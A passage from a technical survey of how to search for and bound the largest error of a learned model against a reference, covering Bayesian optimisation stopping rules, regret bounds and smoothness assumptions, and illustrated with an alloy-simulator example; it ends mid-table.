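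BayesWarp found between 15% and 132% more failures than the best competing method. It changed the prediction for every photograph used as a seed, but for only 47 and 49 of the 100 digits. The boxes help, since removing them reduced the number of failures found by between 40% and 53%.

The last column seems to show that the Bayesian search matters even more, but it is weak evidence until someone reproduces the comparison. In the unrounded figures, the count for random changes is 5% of BayesWarp's count for each of the six networks, to the last decimal place. Six separate experiments would hardly ever agree so closely. The digit results are also hard to explain. The grid there has a single cell, so the search varies only one number, and thousands of random values should cover its range very finely. Yet random changes found a failure for only 3% of the seeds on LeNet-4, compared with 47% for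 the guided search.

A "failure" in this study is any change in the predicted class. Nobody checked whether the altered image still showed the same object, so the gold standard is the assumption that the seed's label still applies. Duan and colleagues describe the failures as violations of stability rather than correctness. As an indirect check, they used another network to compare each altered image with its seed. The similarity was at least 0.8 out of 1 for 71% of BayesWarp's failures, and below 0.6 for 7%. Retraining on 1,000 of the failures raised test accuracy by 0.4 to 0.7 percentage points on the three networks for which they give exact figures. This suggests that most of the assumed labels were right.

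The search cannot find faults that depend on the background outside the boxes, and the grid is too coarse to represent fine patterns. BayesWarp adds random pixel noise when progress stalls, but the surrogate does not include that noise, so it cannot guide it. All the tests start from images the model classified correctly, so they reveal little about kinds of image missing from the seeds.

The counts also don't measure how large the errors are. An image that the model classifies as a dog with 51% confidence counts the same as one it classifies with 99% confidence. The program already computes p_t − p_o for every image it tries, so reporting the highest value for each seed would give the largest error found, provided a person had confirmed that the image still showed the original object.

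## Deciding when to stop

A user who has set a tolerance may only need to know whether the deviation exceeds it anywhere. In that case, the search can stop at the first verified deviation above the tolerance. If the metallurgist could accept errors of up to 0.5, for example, the first mixture with an error above 0.5 would be enough to reject the network, and the search would not need to continue to 0.59.

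With an exact simulator, a single query showing a departure above the tolerance is enough to confirm it. With a noisy simulator, the measured departure may exceed the tolerance by chance, so the user should repeat the query at that input and judge by the new answers alone.

*Lenient Regret and Good-Action Identification in Gaussian Process Bandits* (Cai, Gomes and Scarlett, 2021) studies the search for a single input whose value is above a known threshold. This is easier than mapping a level set, which requires classifying every input as above or below the threshold. Algorithms that used the threshold often found such an input sooner than standard searches for the maximum.

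Knowing the tolerance can change the best next query. Suppose the tolerance is 0.5, the largest departure found so far is 0.3, and the surrogate's predictions for two inputs are 0.35 ± 0.05 and 0.20 ± 0.20 (mean ± standard deviation). Expected improvement is higher for the first input (0.054 against 0.040), but the second is about 50 times as likely to exceed the tolerance (6.7% against 0.13%).

If no query exceeds the tolerance, the user needs a rule for when to stop searching. *Part-X* (2021), a method for testing engineered systems, estimates the probability that a failure exists somewhere in the domain. It divides the domain into regions, fits a Gaussian process surrogate in each, and stops dividing a region once even the surrogate's worst predicted score there is clearly on one side of the failure level. Any such estimate depends on the surrogate, because no finite set of queries can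 rule out what Cai and colleagues call "a very small and narrow bump hidden in an otherwise flat function".

### Budgets and flat curves

Most searches end when a fixed budget runs out. According to *Deterministic Global Optimization of the Acquisition Function in Bayesian Optimization* (2025), this is practical but does not guarantee that the search has converged. The number of queries depends on the user's resources and is unrelated to how narrow the region of greatest departure is.

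Another common rule ends the search when the largest departure found so far has not changed for some number of queries, typically 10, 30 or 50. Makarova, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *Automatic Termination for Hyperparameter Optimization*, object that the user has to choose this number before seeing the data. A run of queries without improvement is also weak evidence that no larger departure exists. If 50 further inputs drawn at random all give smaller departures, the user can be 95% confident only that less than 5.8% of the domain would give a larger one. A guided search does not support even that conclusion, because it chose the 50 inputs with a surrogate that may be wrong about where to look.

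*Stopping Bayesian Optimization with Probabilistic Regret Bounds* (Wilson, 2024) gives an example of both problems. On a standard test function with six inputs, a third of the runs settled on the second-best solution and had not found the best one after 256 queries. The progress curves for those runs would have levelled off as if the search were complete.

A third kind of rule ends the search when the acquisition score becomes small. In *Cost-aware Stopping for Bayesian Optimization*, Xie, Cai and colleagues (2025) stop when no input's expected improvement is worth the cost of querying it. They prove that, with a suitable acquisition function, the expected sum of simple regret and query costs is no worse than if the search had ended after its first query. To use the rule, the metallurgist would have to express the cost of a simulator run in units of deviation.

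This rule limits the effort put into the search, but it doesn't bound the largest deviation. Suppose 1,000 independent inputs each have a 0.1% chance of beating the largest deviation found so far by 0.5. The expected improvement at each is only 0.0005, so the search would end if the rule required at least 0.001 per query. Yet there is a 63% chance that at least one of these inputs has a larger deviation. An assurance statement needs the probability that any input in the whole domain does.

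### Getting within ε of the maximum

The *(ε, δ) criterion* uses that probability. If f* is the largest deviation in the search domain and x⁺ is the best input found, the search ends when, under the surrogate,

P(f* − f(x⁺) ≤ ε) ≥ 1 − δ

The difference f* − f(x⁺) is the simple regret. The user chooses ε, the regret they will accept, and δ, the risk they will accept of a regret larger than ε.

Suppose the alloy search had ended by this criterion with ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05. The largest error it measured was 0.59, and the simulator's outputs are exact. The metallurgist could then say that, if the surrogate's assumptions hold, there is at least a 95% probability that no permitted mixture has an error above 0.69. The network would pass a tolerance of 0.8. With a tolerance of 0.65, the result would be inconclusive, because 0.65 lies between the largest measured error and the 0.69 limit.

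The tolerance also determines how small ε has to be. With a record of 0.59 and a tolerance of 0.8, an ε of 0.21 is enough, and further queries to reduce it to 0.1 would not change the decision. If the record were 0.78, ε would have to be 0.02.

If the search maximises the squared error, the limit must also be on the squared scale, so 0.1 becomes 0.69² − 0.59², or 0.128. If the answers are noisy, the user has to add ε to an upper bound on the true deviation at x⁺ instead of to the reading itself.

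When each query is an error rate over a dataset, the size of the dataset limits how small a useful ε can be. Makarova and colleagues argue that reducing the regret below the statistical error of the measurements has little benefit. An error rate of 7.1% measured on 10,000 images has a standard error of about 0.26 percentage points. With only 50 images, the standard error is about 3.6 points, so certifying the maximum to within one point would mean little.

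### The gap between confidence bounds

The simplest way to check the criterion uses bounds that the search already computes. If the upper confidence bound holds everywhere, the true maximum cannot exceed the bound's highest value. Makarova and colleagues therefore subtract the highest lower bound among the queried inputs from the highest upper bound in the domain, and stop the search when the difference is small enough. When queries return exact values, the highest lower bound is the largest value found so far.

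They tested this on 200 runs that tuned neural networks. With a permitted regret of 0.01, the rule ended every run, but 41 of them (20%) had a larger regret. With 0.0001, it ended 112 runs, and 12 of those (10.7%) exceeded the permitted regret. The surrogate behind these bounds used only the better half of the evaluations, which gave tighter bounds in a preliminary test. In a deviation search, that would mean discarding the queries that show where the model is accurate.

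The multiplier β in the bounds is a further difficulty. A multiplier of 1.96 gives a 95% interval at one input, but the bounds must hold at every input at once. Wilson ran the gap rule on random functions of six variables, with a multiplier of about 2.2 at the typical stopping point. Only half of the runs ended within the permitted distance of the optimum, even though the surrogate had the true kernel.

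### Wilson's rule

Wilson avoids the multiplier by estimating the probability in the criterion directly. After each query, the procedure is:

1. Draw a random function from the surrogate, given all the data so far.
2. Find the function's maximum, by trying many random inputs and climbing from the best of them.
3. Subtract the function's value at the best input found by the search, and count a success if the difference is at most ε.
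4. Repeat with new random functions, and use the share of successes as the estimate of the probability.

None of this requires an answer from the gold standard. It also suits the signed-difference surrogate, because the user can draw functions for a(x) − A(x), take their absolute values and maximise those.

Stopping based on this estimate can be a mistake for two reasons, so Wilson divides δ between them. *Model risk* is the chance that the regret exceeds ε even though the surrogate correctly gives a high probability that it does not. *Estimation risk* is the chance that the random draws make this probability look higher than it is. If δ = 5% is split equally, the search ends when the estimated probability is at least 97.5%, and there must be enough draws to keep the chance of a wrong decision below 2.5%.

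To save computing time, the procedure starts with 64 draws and adds more only while the confidence interval for the share of successes contains 97.5%. The share is usually far lower early in a search, so few draws are needed then, but more are needed near the end. Even if every draw succeeds, a single test needs 174 draws to put the whole interval above 97.5%. Testing after every query takes more draws still, because the 2.5% chance of error has to cover all the tests.

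Wilson proves that the search eventually ends and that the returned input meets the criterion under the surrogate. The proof assumes that the domain is a box, that the kernel changes gradually, and that the queries would eventually come arbitrarily close to every input if the search continued. Choosing a small share of the queries at random ensures that the last assumption holds.

The proof also assumes that step 2 finds each function's true maximum. If the climb misses it, the difference in step 3 is too small and the estimate is too optimistic. Wilson's first checks suggest that these errors are small, but they could grow with the number of variables.

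### Tests with right and wrong surrogates

Wilson ran 100 searches on most test problems, with δ = 5% and usually ε = 0.1. The "first reached" column shows when a search first queried an input within ε of the optimum, which can only be determined if the optimum is known. Both query counts are medians, and the table includes only the random functions with little noise.

| Problem | Inputs | First reached | Rule ended search | Within ε |
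|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random function, true kernel | 2 | 10 | 17 | 97% |
| Random function, true kernel | 4 | 27 | 64 | 99% |
| Random function, true kernel | 6 | 40 | 134 | 98% |
| Random function, fitted kernel | 4 | 35 | 61 | 88% |
| Branin function, fitted kernel | 2 | 19 | 33 | 99% |
| Hartmann function, fitted kernel | 6 | 36 | 40 | 64% |

With the true kernel, the stopping rule met its 95% target every time. Confirming the optimum took longer than finding it. With six inputs, the typical search found a good enough input after 40 queries and needed about 94 more to establish that nothing much better existed. A budget based on how quickly Bayesian optimisation finds maxima is therefore likely to be too small to support a claim about the maximum.

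The rule did worse when the search had to fit the kernel to the data. On the random functions, some searches underestimated the variance and ended too early. The 12 failed searches typically missed the optimum by about 0.3, three times ε. If the alloy search missed by as much, the true maximum would be about 0.9 instead of at most 0.69, and the network would not meet the tolerance of 0.8.

On the six-input Hartmann function, a third of the runs never found the best solution. In those runs, the surrogate had overestimated the function's smoothness. They fell short by only 0.12, so they would have counted as successes with a slightly larger ε, but the surrogate's confidence estimate was still wrong. Wilson also found it easy to construct other cases in which a poor fit led to bad stopping decisions.

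Wilson recommends guarding against such fits by using cautious kernel settings or averaging over many settings, as described earlier. Wilson also recommends a large fixed budget in case a poor fit keeps the search going far too long.

### A limit from regret bounds

*Regret-Based (ε, δ)-optimal Stopping Criteria for Bayesian Optimization* (Wang, Wang and Wei, 2026) also uses confidence bounds, but with a multiplier justified by theory. Its rule is for searches that always query the input with the highest upper confidence bound.

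At query t, let xₜ be the chosen input, σ(xₜ) the surrogate's standard deviation there before the answer arrives, and √βₜ the multiplier. If the bounds hold, the true maximum is no higher than the upper bound at xₜ, and the deviation at xₜ is no lower than its lower bound. The two bounds are 2√βₜ σ(xₜ) apart, which leads to the older limit that Wang and colleagues improve on:

f* − f(xₜ) ≤ 2√βₜ σ(xₜ) + 1/t²

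The last term allows for the gaps in a grid of inputs that the proof uses to cover the domain. The multiplier comes from

βₜ = 2 ln(4πₜ/δ) + 2d ln(d t² b r √ln(4da/δ)), where πₜ = π²t²/6

Here d is the number of input variables, r is the width of the domain in each direction, and a and b describe how likely the deviation is to have steep slopes.

Take three variables, query 50 and δ = 0.05, with a, b and r all equal to 1. Then πₜ is 4,112, the first part of βₜ is 25.4 and the second is 58.6. Their sum is 84.0, so the multiplier is about 9.2. To certify ε = 0.1, the surrogate needs

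σ(xₜ) ≤ (0.1 − 0.0004) / (2 × 9.17) = 0.0054

The standard deviation before any query is 1, so the search has to reduce it by a factor of about 180 at that input. If each reading had noise with a standard deviation of 0.01, four readings at exactly that input would only just be enough.

The multiplier is so large because it makes both bounds hold across the whole grid and at every query. Wang and colleagues point out that only the upper bound needs to hold across the whole grid, since nobody knows where the maximum is. The lower bound has to hold only at xₜ, because the search chooses that input before seeing the answer. In the example, the lower bound's multiplier falls from 9.2 to about 4.3, and the standard deviation needed rises to about 0.0074. Wang and colleagues also adjust the grid at each query and use one-sided bounds.

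In their tests, the new limit was typically 36% narrower than the old one and never wider. It took 0.9 milliseconds per query to compute. On random functions of two variables with little noise and a known kernel, the new limit ended 48 of 50 searches within the budget, compared with 18 for the old one.

The guarantee assumes that the deviation is a random draw from the surrogate's Gaussian process and that the noise is normal with constant variance. A squared difference is never negative, so it cannot be such a draw. A user could instead search for over-prediction and under-prediction separately, with half of δ for each. The constants a and b are also unknown in practice. Wang and colleagues set both to 1 and found that changing either by a factor of ten usually made little difference, although the success rate on one test function rose from 70% to 86%.

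The user can also check the surrogate with this inequality, without making extra queries. The true maximum is at least as high as the record, so if the answers are exact, each new deviation should fall short of the record by no more than the computed limit. If the record is 0.59, the limit is 0.1 and the new query returns 0.40, the shortfall is 0.19, so at least one of the bounds was wrong and the user should not rely on the certificate.

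### How the two rules compare

Wang and colleagues ran both rules with 50 random seeds per problem and a target success rate of 95%. Each cell gives the average number of queries and the share of searches that ended within ε of the optimum. The random functions are again the less noisy ones.

| Problem | Inputs | Wilson's rule | Wang and colleagues' rule | Full budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random function, true kernel | 2 | 6 (98%) | 77 (100%) | 128 (100%) |
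| Random function, true kernel | 6 | 14 (96%) | 483 (100%) | 512 (100%) |
| Random function, fitted kernel | 2 | 6 (88%) | 29 (94%) | 128 (100%) |
| Random function, fitted kernel | 6 | 8 (20%) | 124 (72%) | 512 (100%) |
| Levy function, fitted kernel | 4 | 46 (42%) | 49 (42%) | 96 (98%) |
| Tuning a random forest | 5 | 15 (62%) | 57 (78%) | 128 (94%) |

When the kernel was right, Wilson's rule met the target with far fewer queries than the other rule, about 3% as many with six inputs. The theoretical limit was so conservative that it stopped only 12 of the 50 searches before the budget ran out.

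The newer rule's caution helped when the kernel had to be fitted. Wilson's rule ended the six-input searches after an average of eight queries, far too few to fit a kernel over six variables reliably, and four out of five of those searches missed the target. Requiring a minimum number of queries before the first test, as Makarova and colleagues did with 20, would prevent the worst of these early stops. The newer rule succeeded more often, but it still missed the target on every fitted-kernel problem in the table. Over all 14 problems, its average success rate was 83.7%, against 70.6% for Wilson's rule.

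The last column is the most useful for assurance. Using the full budget was at least as successful as either rule on every problem, and on the Levy function it raised the success rate from 42% to 98%. Stopping early makes sense when tuning a model, if a slightly worse setting does little harm. A user who wants to know how wrong a model can be has more reason to use the full query budget, and to use a stopping rule mainly to calculate the limit they report.

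A single test at a query number fixed in advance also gives a tighter limit, because a rule applied after every query has to allow for many chances of a false certificate. In the three-variable example, the standard deviation only has to fall to about 0.009, instead of about 0.0074, to certify ε = 0.1 at query 50. The user has to commit to that single test beforehand, because testing again whenever the limit is too high brings back the extra chances of a false certificate.

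## What a finished search does and does not guarantee

The largest deviation a search finds is a lower bound on the true maximum. If the simulator is right and the alloy network is off by 0.59 on one permitted mixture, the network's largest error is at least 0.59. This holds for any kernel or acquisition function that led to that mixture, and anyone with the simulator can confirm the error in one run.

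When the gold standard is noisy, the largest measured over-prediction tends to be too high. If a learned model were perfect and an expert's answers had a random error with a standard deviation of 0.05, the largest apparent over-prediction among 400 answers would still be about 0.15. Re-estimating the over-prediction from fresh answers at the reported input removes this bias.

A search that finds no large deviation proves only that there is none at the inputs it queried. One NIPS referee of the paper by Gopakumar and colleagues took the method to mean that "the overall system won't be producing larger errors". That is true only if the search has found the largest deviation in the whole domain.

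A failed search is more reassuring if it was likely to find a large error had one existed. Suppose the metallurgist thinks there is a 30% chance that some permitted mixture has an error above 0.8. A failed search lowers that chance to 4% if the search would find such a mixture 90% of the time, but only to 26% if it would find one 20% of the time. Theoretical results called regret bounds limit how far below the maximum a search can end, provided that the deviation is the kind of function the surrogate assumes.

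### The bound for upper-confidence search

In *Gaussian Process Optimization in the Bandit Setting* (2009), Srinivas, Kakade and colleagues proved the first bounds of this kind for common kernels. Their search always queries the input with the highest upper confidence bound. They bound its *cumulative regret*, which is the sum of how far each of the T queries fell short of the true maximum. The best query is at least as good as the average one, so the simple regret is at most the cumulative regret divided by T.

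The proof has four steps:

1. With probability at least 1 − δ, the deviation stays within √β standard deviations of the surrogate's mean, at every input in a fine grid and in every round.
2. Each query then falls short of the maximum by at most about 2√β σ(xₜ), the limit that Wang and colleagues tightened for their stopping rule.
3. If v is the variance of the noise, the answer at xₜ provides ½ ln(1 + σ²(xₜ)/v) units of information about the deviation. A large possible shortfall therefore means an informative query.
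4. T queries cannot provide more than the maximum information gain, γ_T, so the shortfalls cannot stay large for ever.

The result is that, with probability at least 1 − δ,

cumulative regret ≤ √(C T β_T γ_T) + 2, where C = 8/ln(1 + 1/v)

As an example of step 3, if the noise has a standard deviation of 0.1, a query provides 2.3 units of information where the surrogate's standard deviation is 1, 0.35 units where it is 0.1, and only 0.005 units where it is 0.01.

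For the squared exponential kernel, γ_T grows no faster than (ln T)^(d+1) and β_T grows like ln T. The limit on simple regret is therefore of the order of

√((ln T)^(d+2) / T)

The theorem holds under these conditions:

- The deviation is a random draw from a Gaussian process with exactly the kernel and length scale that the search uses.
- The noise is normal, and the user knows its variance.
- The kernel is smooth enough. The squared exponential kernel qualifies, and so do Matérn kernels whose smoothness parameter ν is above 2, such as Matérn-5/2.
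- Every query is the true maximiser of the acquisition score. If the optimiser stops at a lower peak whose score is 0.05 below the highest, the limit for that round rises by 0.05.
- The multiplier √β follows the prescribed formula. In their own experiments, Srinivas and colleagues got better results after dividing β by 5, but a user who does the same gives up the guarantee.

A second theorem allows the deviation to be any fixed function whose *norm* is below a known limit, rather than a random draw. The norm, which depends on the kernel, measures how large and how rough a function is, so a tall, narrow spike has a large norm. The multiplier in this theorem is much larger. With δ = 0.05 and the same noise, the formula puts it above 1,000 after 400 queries.

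Later work greatly reduced the multiplier. *Misspecified Gaussian Process Bandit Optimization* (Bogunovic and Krause, 2021) uses roughly the limit on the norm plus √(2 ln(1/δ) + 2I), where I is the information gained so far. If I is 50, the second term is about 10.

*On Information Gain and Regret Bounds in Gaussian Process Bandits* (2020) reports the original bounds on cumulative regret as order √(γ_T T) for a random draw and γ_T √T for a fixed function. Neither theorem includes the other. A function drawn from the Gaussian process is rougher than any function with a finite norm, so the user has to decide which assumption is more believable.

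### What the bound comes to after 400 queries

The search for the alloy network's largest average error had seven inputs and up to 400 queries. With all constants set to 1, the bound for the squared exponential kernel is

√((ln 400)⁹ / 400) ≈ 158

The search found an error of 0.59, and the later search on single phases found 1.05, so a limit of 158 on what might remain is useless. As queries are added, the limit first rises, to 219 at about 8,100 queries, and falls to 1 only at about 2.5 × 10¹³ queries, which would take 48 million years at one minute per query.

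The formula describes growth and leaves out the constants, so the figure of 158 is not a real limit either. Setting the constants to 1 implies an information gain of 1.7 million units, but 400 answers with a noise standard deviation of 0.1 can provide at most 923.

The explicit theorem gives a fairer figure. With δ = 0.05 and the constants for the domain's width and the deviation's slopes set to 1, the multiplier √β is 15.5. The upper bound on simple regret is then between 2.4 and 31 times the surrogate's initial standard deviation, depending on how much information 400 queries can provide under the kernel. Even a bound of 2.4 times is too large for an assurance statement.

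In the introduction to their 2018 paper, Gopakumar and colleagues quote a much smaller rate for the same kernel, √(d ln T / T), which gives 0.32. This conflicts with their own lemma, which contains γ_T and again gives 158. The smaller rate is close to the one Srinivas and colleagues prove for linear functions, d/√T up to logarithms, or 0.35 here, but a linear deviation would be far easier to search than a curved one.

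Newer proofs improve the dependence on the number of queries. In *Improved Regret Bounds for Gaussian Process Upper Confidence Bound in Bayesian Optimization*, Iwazaki (2025) observes that a successful search queries mostly near the maximum, so its queries repeat much of the same information. If all 400 queries were at one input, they would provide only 5.3 units of information, far below the 923 that unrelated queries could provide. Accounting for this repetition reduces the rate to ln T/√T for the squared exponential kernel.

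*Bayesian Optimization with Expected Improvement* (2025) gives a rate for expected improvement with Matérn kernels and noisy answers. The table compares these rates for seven inputs, again with all constants set to 1:

| Rate | Value at 400 queries | Queries needed for 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Srinivas and colleagues, squared exponential | 158 | 1.3 × 10¹⁶ |
| Introduction to the 2018 paper | 0.32 | 6,100 |
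| Iwazaki, squared exponential | 0.30 | 8,100 |
| Expected improvement, Matérn-5/2 | 1.0 | 2 × 10⁹ |

The metallurgist cannot simply add 0.30 to the largest error found, because Iwazaki's bound has hidden constants. These depend on the number of inputs, the length scale, the noise and the deviation, including how far its highest peak rises above the second highest. Nobody knows the heights of these peaks before the search, and the constants are worse when the two are close. Iwazaki claims an improvement only in the dependence on T, and notes that the bound could become useless if the number of inputs grew even slowly with T.

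For Matérn kernels, the best version of the result requires 2ν + d ≤ ν². Matérn-5/2 meets this condition only with one input variable. With seven inputs, ν would have to be at least 3.83, so the deviation would have to be smoother.

Takeno and Iwazaki (2026), in *On Regret Bounds of Thompson Sampling for Bayesian Optimization*, relax this condition and extend the improved rate to Thompson sampling. They also give a limit for Thompson sampling that rises more slowly as the required confidence increases. It grows in proportion to 1/√δ instead of 1/δ, so at δ = 0.05 the factor falls from 20 to about 4.5.

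A high-probability regret bound for Thompson sampling cannot depend on the failure probability δ as weakly as ln(1/δ), the kind of dependence known for upper-confidence search. Takeno and Iwazaki construct a problem with two inputs on which Thompson sampling has a cumulative regret of at least T/2 over T evaluations with probability at least c/T¹⁷, where c is a positive constant. They point out that this probability is negligible in practice, but it is large enough to rule out a bound with ln(1/δ) dependence.

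### A fault between the queries

Dividing each of the alloy network's seven input ranges into ten equal parts splits its domain into 10⁷ cells. The 400 queries can land in at most 400 of them, so at least 99.996% of the cells contain no query. If we added a bump of any height to the deviation inside one of these cells, falling to zero at the cell's edge, every query would return the same value as before. We therefore cannot tell from the data whether such a bump exists.

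Choosing queries more cleverly does not help. Until a query lands in the bump's cell, the search gets the same answers wherever the bump is, so those answers cannot guide it towards the bump. If the bump is equally likely to be in any cell, 400 queries have at most a 0.004% chance of landing in its cell. A 50% chance takes five million queries. This holds for every method that learns about the deviation only by querying it, even when the answers are exact.

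*Lower Bounds on Regret for Noisy Gaussian Process Bandit Optimization* (Scarlett, Bogunovic and Cevher, 2017) proves a formal version of this argument. The proof uses functions that differ only in the position of one peak, of height 2ε. The peaks are far enough apart that no input comes within ε of the maximum for more than one function. A search that guarantees a regret of at most ε on all of them must identify which function it is searching. If each peak has width w and the domain has width 1 in each of d dimensions, there are about (1/w)^d such functions.

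The limit on the norm determines how narrow the peaks can be. Under a Matérn kernel, doubling a bump's height doubles its norm, and halving its width multiplies the norm by about 2^ν, or 5.7 for Matérn-5/2. If B is the limit on the norm and v the noise variance, any search that guarantees an average regret of at most ε needs a number of queries of at least the order of

- (v/ε²) × (B/ε)^(d/ν) for a Matérn kernel
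- (v/ε²) × (ln(B/ε))^(d/2) for the squared exponential kernel

With seven inputs and B/ε = 100, the last factor is about 400,000 for Matérn-5/2 and about 210 for the squared exponential kernel. Any bump that is exactly zero outside its own cell has an infinite norm under the squared exponential kernel, so the kernel excludes such bumps. The peaks it allows have faint tails across the whole domain, which give a search some information about their location.

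*On Lower Bounds for Standard and Robust Gaussian Process Bandit Optimization* (Cai and Scarlett, 2020) gives a simpler proof of the lower bound on the number of queries and adds a factor of ln(1/δ), where δ is the permitted chance of failure. Reducing δ from 10% to 1% therefore doubles the bound. For Matérn kernels, the proof also works with bumps that are exactly zero outside their cells.

So the 400 answers can't rule out the hidden bump without the smoothness assumption. The user makes that assumption by choosing a kernel and a length scale, and the choice matters a great deal in seven dimensions. If the length scale is a tenth of the domain's width, at most 0.02% of the domain is within one length scale of any of the 400 queries. If it is half the width, 128 well-placed queries are enough to bring nearly all of the domain within one length scale of a query.

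Queries can refute the smoothness assumption but cannot confirm it. If a new answer falls far outside the surrogate's predicted range, something is wrong with the kernel. If every answer falls inside the range, the deviation may be smooth everywhere, or only around the inputs queried so far. Testing the surrogate by leaving out one query at a time has the same weakness, because it checks predictions only at inputs the search chose.

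Other evidence has to come from knowledge of the two functions. A user can compute the slopes of a neural network directly to see how sharply the learned model varies. Evidence about the target has to come from the underlying science, which may give a reason to avoid a very smooth kernel. For example, the amount of a phase in an alloy can be zero up to some copper content and then start to rise, which puts a kink in the target. A proven limit on how steep the deviation can be would also rule out tall, narrow bumps.

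The user can also estimate which faults a search would probably detect. One way is to treat the surrogate's final mean as the true deviation, add an artificial bump at a random place and run the whole search again on the result. Repeating this many times gives the detection rate for bumps of a chosen height and width, the figure missing from the metallurgist's calculation above, and needs no answers from the gold standard. The chance that the real deviation has such a bump remains a matter of judgement.

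### When the kernel is wrong

Bogunovic and Krause study searches in which the assumption of a small norm is only nearly right. Some function with a norm of at most B must lie within ε of the true function everywhere, but the true function's own norm can be larger. The usual confidence bounds then no longer hold, because the surrogate treats the part of the true function it cannot represent as signal or noise.

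If the user knows ε, wider bounds solve the problem. The multiplier increases by

ε √(t/v)

where t is the number of queries and v is the noise variance used in the surrogate. For ε = 0.05, t = 400 and a noise standard deviation of 0.1, this adds 10 to the multiplier. The correction grows with the number of queries because the errors from the wrong assumption do not average out as random noise does.

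Bogunovic and Krause also give a method that does not need ε. It works in stages, each twice as long as the one before. In each stage, it queries where the surrogate is most uncertain, then drops the inputs whose upper bound is below the highest lower bound. It may drop the true maximum because its bounds can be wrong, but Bogunovic and Krause prove that it keeps an input nearly as good. The gap between the two depends on ε, so a user who does not know ε still cannot state a limit on the largest deviation.

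For both methods, the wrong assumption adds a term of order ε√γ_T to the average regret. In general, no method can reduce this term below order ε, because the part of the function that the kernel cannot represent may itself be a hidden bump about ε high.

*Sharper Guarantees for Misspecified Kernelized Bandit Optimization* (Maran and Szepesvári, 2026) removes the factor √γ_T from the misspecification term of the bound, under extra conditions on the kernel. Its method divides the domain into parts and fits each one separately, so that a local error in the assumption doesn't distort predictions elsewhere. With ε = 0.05, γ_T = 50 and constants of 1, the misspecification term falls from 0.35 to 0.05. Further queries reduce the rest of the bound but not this term.

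An unknown length scale is a more common problem, since almost every user has to estimate it from the queries. *Bayesian Optimization of CVaR with Unknown Hyperparameters* (2026) describes a method from 2019 that shortens the length scale as the search goes on. A shorter length scale allows rougher functions, eventually including the true one. But the schedule does not depend on the data and is known to explore too much. After a finite search, the user cannot tell whether the length scale is short enough. If it has reached a tenth of the domain's width, 400 queries provide almost no information about a seven-variable domain.

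Estimating the kernel's settings lowered the success rate of Wang and colleagues' stopping rule from 100% to 72% in six-input tests, and to 60% with more noise. A kernel with the wrong degree of smoothness did less harm in another test, where all 200 searches still ended within the permitted distance of the maximum.

### Deviations that jump

Decision trees and classifiers break the assumption because their outputs can jump, and changing the kernel or the limit on the norm cannot fix this. Bogunovic and Krause note that, with a suitable kernel and a large enough limit on the norm, some permitted function comes as close as you like to any continuous function. But if a function jumps by J, every continuous function is wrong by at least J/2 on one side of the jump, so ε is at least J/2.

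Suppose a decision tree's prediction of an alloy's strength jumps by 0.4 where copper reaches 3%, while the true strength changes gradually. The signed difference between them also jumps by 0.4, so ε is at least 0.2. The theory cannot guarantee an average regret much below 0.2, however many queries the user makes. For a classifier scored 0 when right and 1 when wrong, ε is at least 0.5, which is half the range.

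For the tree, the learned model jumps but the target a(x) does not, so fitting the surrogate to the target instead of the difference avoids the problem. The score then jumps at each split, so the user has to search both sides of every split for the highest score. The fix does not work when the target itself jumps, as an expert's labels do at the border between two classes.

### Why practice is often better

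The theorems must hold for even the hardest function that satisfies their assumptions, and most deviations are easier. In the six-input tests with a known kernel, certifying a result with Wang and colleagues' bound took about 483 queries on average, although the searches had first come within 0.1 of the maximum after about 10.

The average regret is also a loose upper bound on the simple regret, because it includes every query and only the best one matters in a deviation search. If 390 exploratory queries each fall short of the maximum by 0.5 and the last 10 fall short by 0.01, the average regret is about 0.49 but the simple regret is 0.01.

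The guarantees can also be stronger when the answers are exact. Scarlett and colleagues point out that, when the function is a random draw and there is no noise, the cumulative regret can stay below a constant however long the search runs. The average regret then falls in proportion to 1/T, compared with 1/√T at best for the noisy bounds above. The alloy simulator returns exact answers, so the noisy bounds are too pessimistic for it even if their other assumptions hold.

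On temperature and traffic data from real sensors, Srinivas and colleagues found that upper-confidence search did at least as well as standard rules that had no regret bounds at the time. This is good evidence that Bayesian optimisation finds high values efficiently, but weaker evidence that a search has missed nothing. They could score the searches only on functions whose maximum they already knew, and a fault confined to a tiny part of the domain may not resemble any of those functions. Good results in practice justify using a search to look for bad inputs, but a claim that none remain still depends on the smoothness assumption.

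### Retraining on the errors found

Another NIPS referee of the paper by Gopakumar and colleagues raised the case of a developer who adds the errors found by the search to the training data and trains a second, improved model. The developer might then assume, without another search, that the second model's largest error is no bigger than the first's.

That assumption can fail even in a very small example. Suppose a developer fits a straight line to the target a(x) = x² by least squares, using ten training inputs from 0.05 to 0.95 in steps of 0.1. The line is x − 0.1675. On the interval from 0 to 1, its largest error is 0.1675, at both ends. A search returns x = 1, and the developer adds that input to the training data and refits:

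| Model | Error at x = 0 | Error at x = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| First line, x − 0.1675 | 0.168 | 0.168 |
| Refitted line, 1.072x − 0.192 | 0.192 | 0.119 |

Retraining reduced the error the search had found, but it increased the largest error by 14%. A neural network is more flexible than a line and can often correct one region without making another worse, but this is not guaranteed. The search must therefore be repeated on the retrained model, and also on a model retrained on the old data with a new random seed.

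The second search should need fewer queries than the first, because the old answers about the target are still valid. The metallurgist can run the new network on all the old mixtures and compute its errors without running the simulator again. A surrogate fitted to the target needs no change, because it already includes the 1,000 training answers and all the earlier queries.

There is also a way to carry an upper limit from one model to the next. If A₁ is the old model and A₂ the new one, then

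max |a(x) − A₂(x)| ≤ max |a(x) − A₁(x)| + max |A₁(x) − A₂(x)|

The last term compares two fast models, so finding it doesn't require evaluating the gold standard. If the old network is never wrong by more than 0.7 and the two networks never differ by more than 0.1, the new one is never wrong by more than 0.8. But this calculation needs an upper bound on the old network's largest error, and the 0.59 that the search found is only a lower bound.

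## Methods that prove an upper limit on the error

Queries alone cannot prove an upper limit on the largest error, because the error may be larger at an input that was not queried. The user also needs either a full description of both functions or a proven limit on how steeply their difference can change. Random testing requires neither, but it gives an upper limit on how often the model fails, not on how large its error can be.

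### Comparing models whose structure is known

Wei and colleagues compute the exact value of the largest deviation when the user can read the structure of both the learned model and the reference model. The simplest case is a pair of decision trees. A decision tree divides the search domain into boxes, called *leaves*, and gives one fixed output in each. Where a leaf of one tree overlaps a leaf of the other, both outputs are constant, so one comparison gives the deviation for every input in the overlap.

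Suppose there is one input between 0 and 1. The learned model gives 0.2 below 0.5 and 0.9 above it. The reference gives 0.3 below 0.7 and 0.8 above it. Three pairs of leaves overlap:

| Input range | Learned model | Reference | Deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
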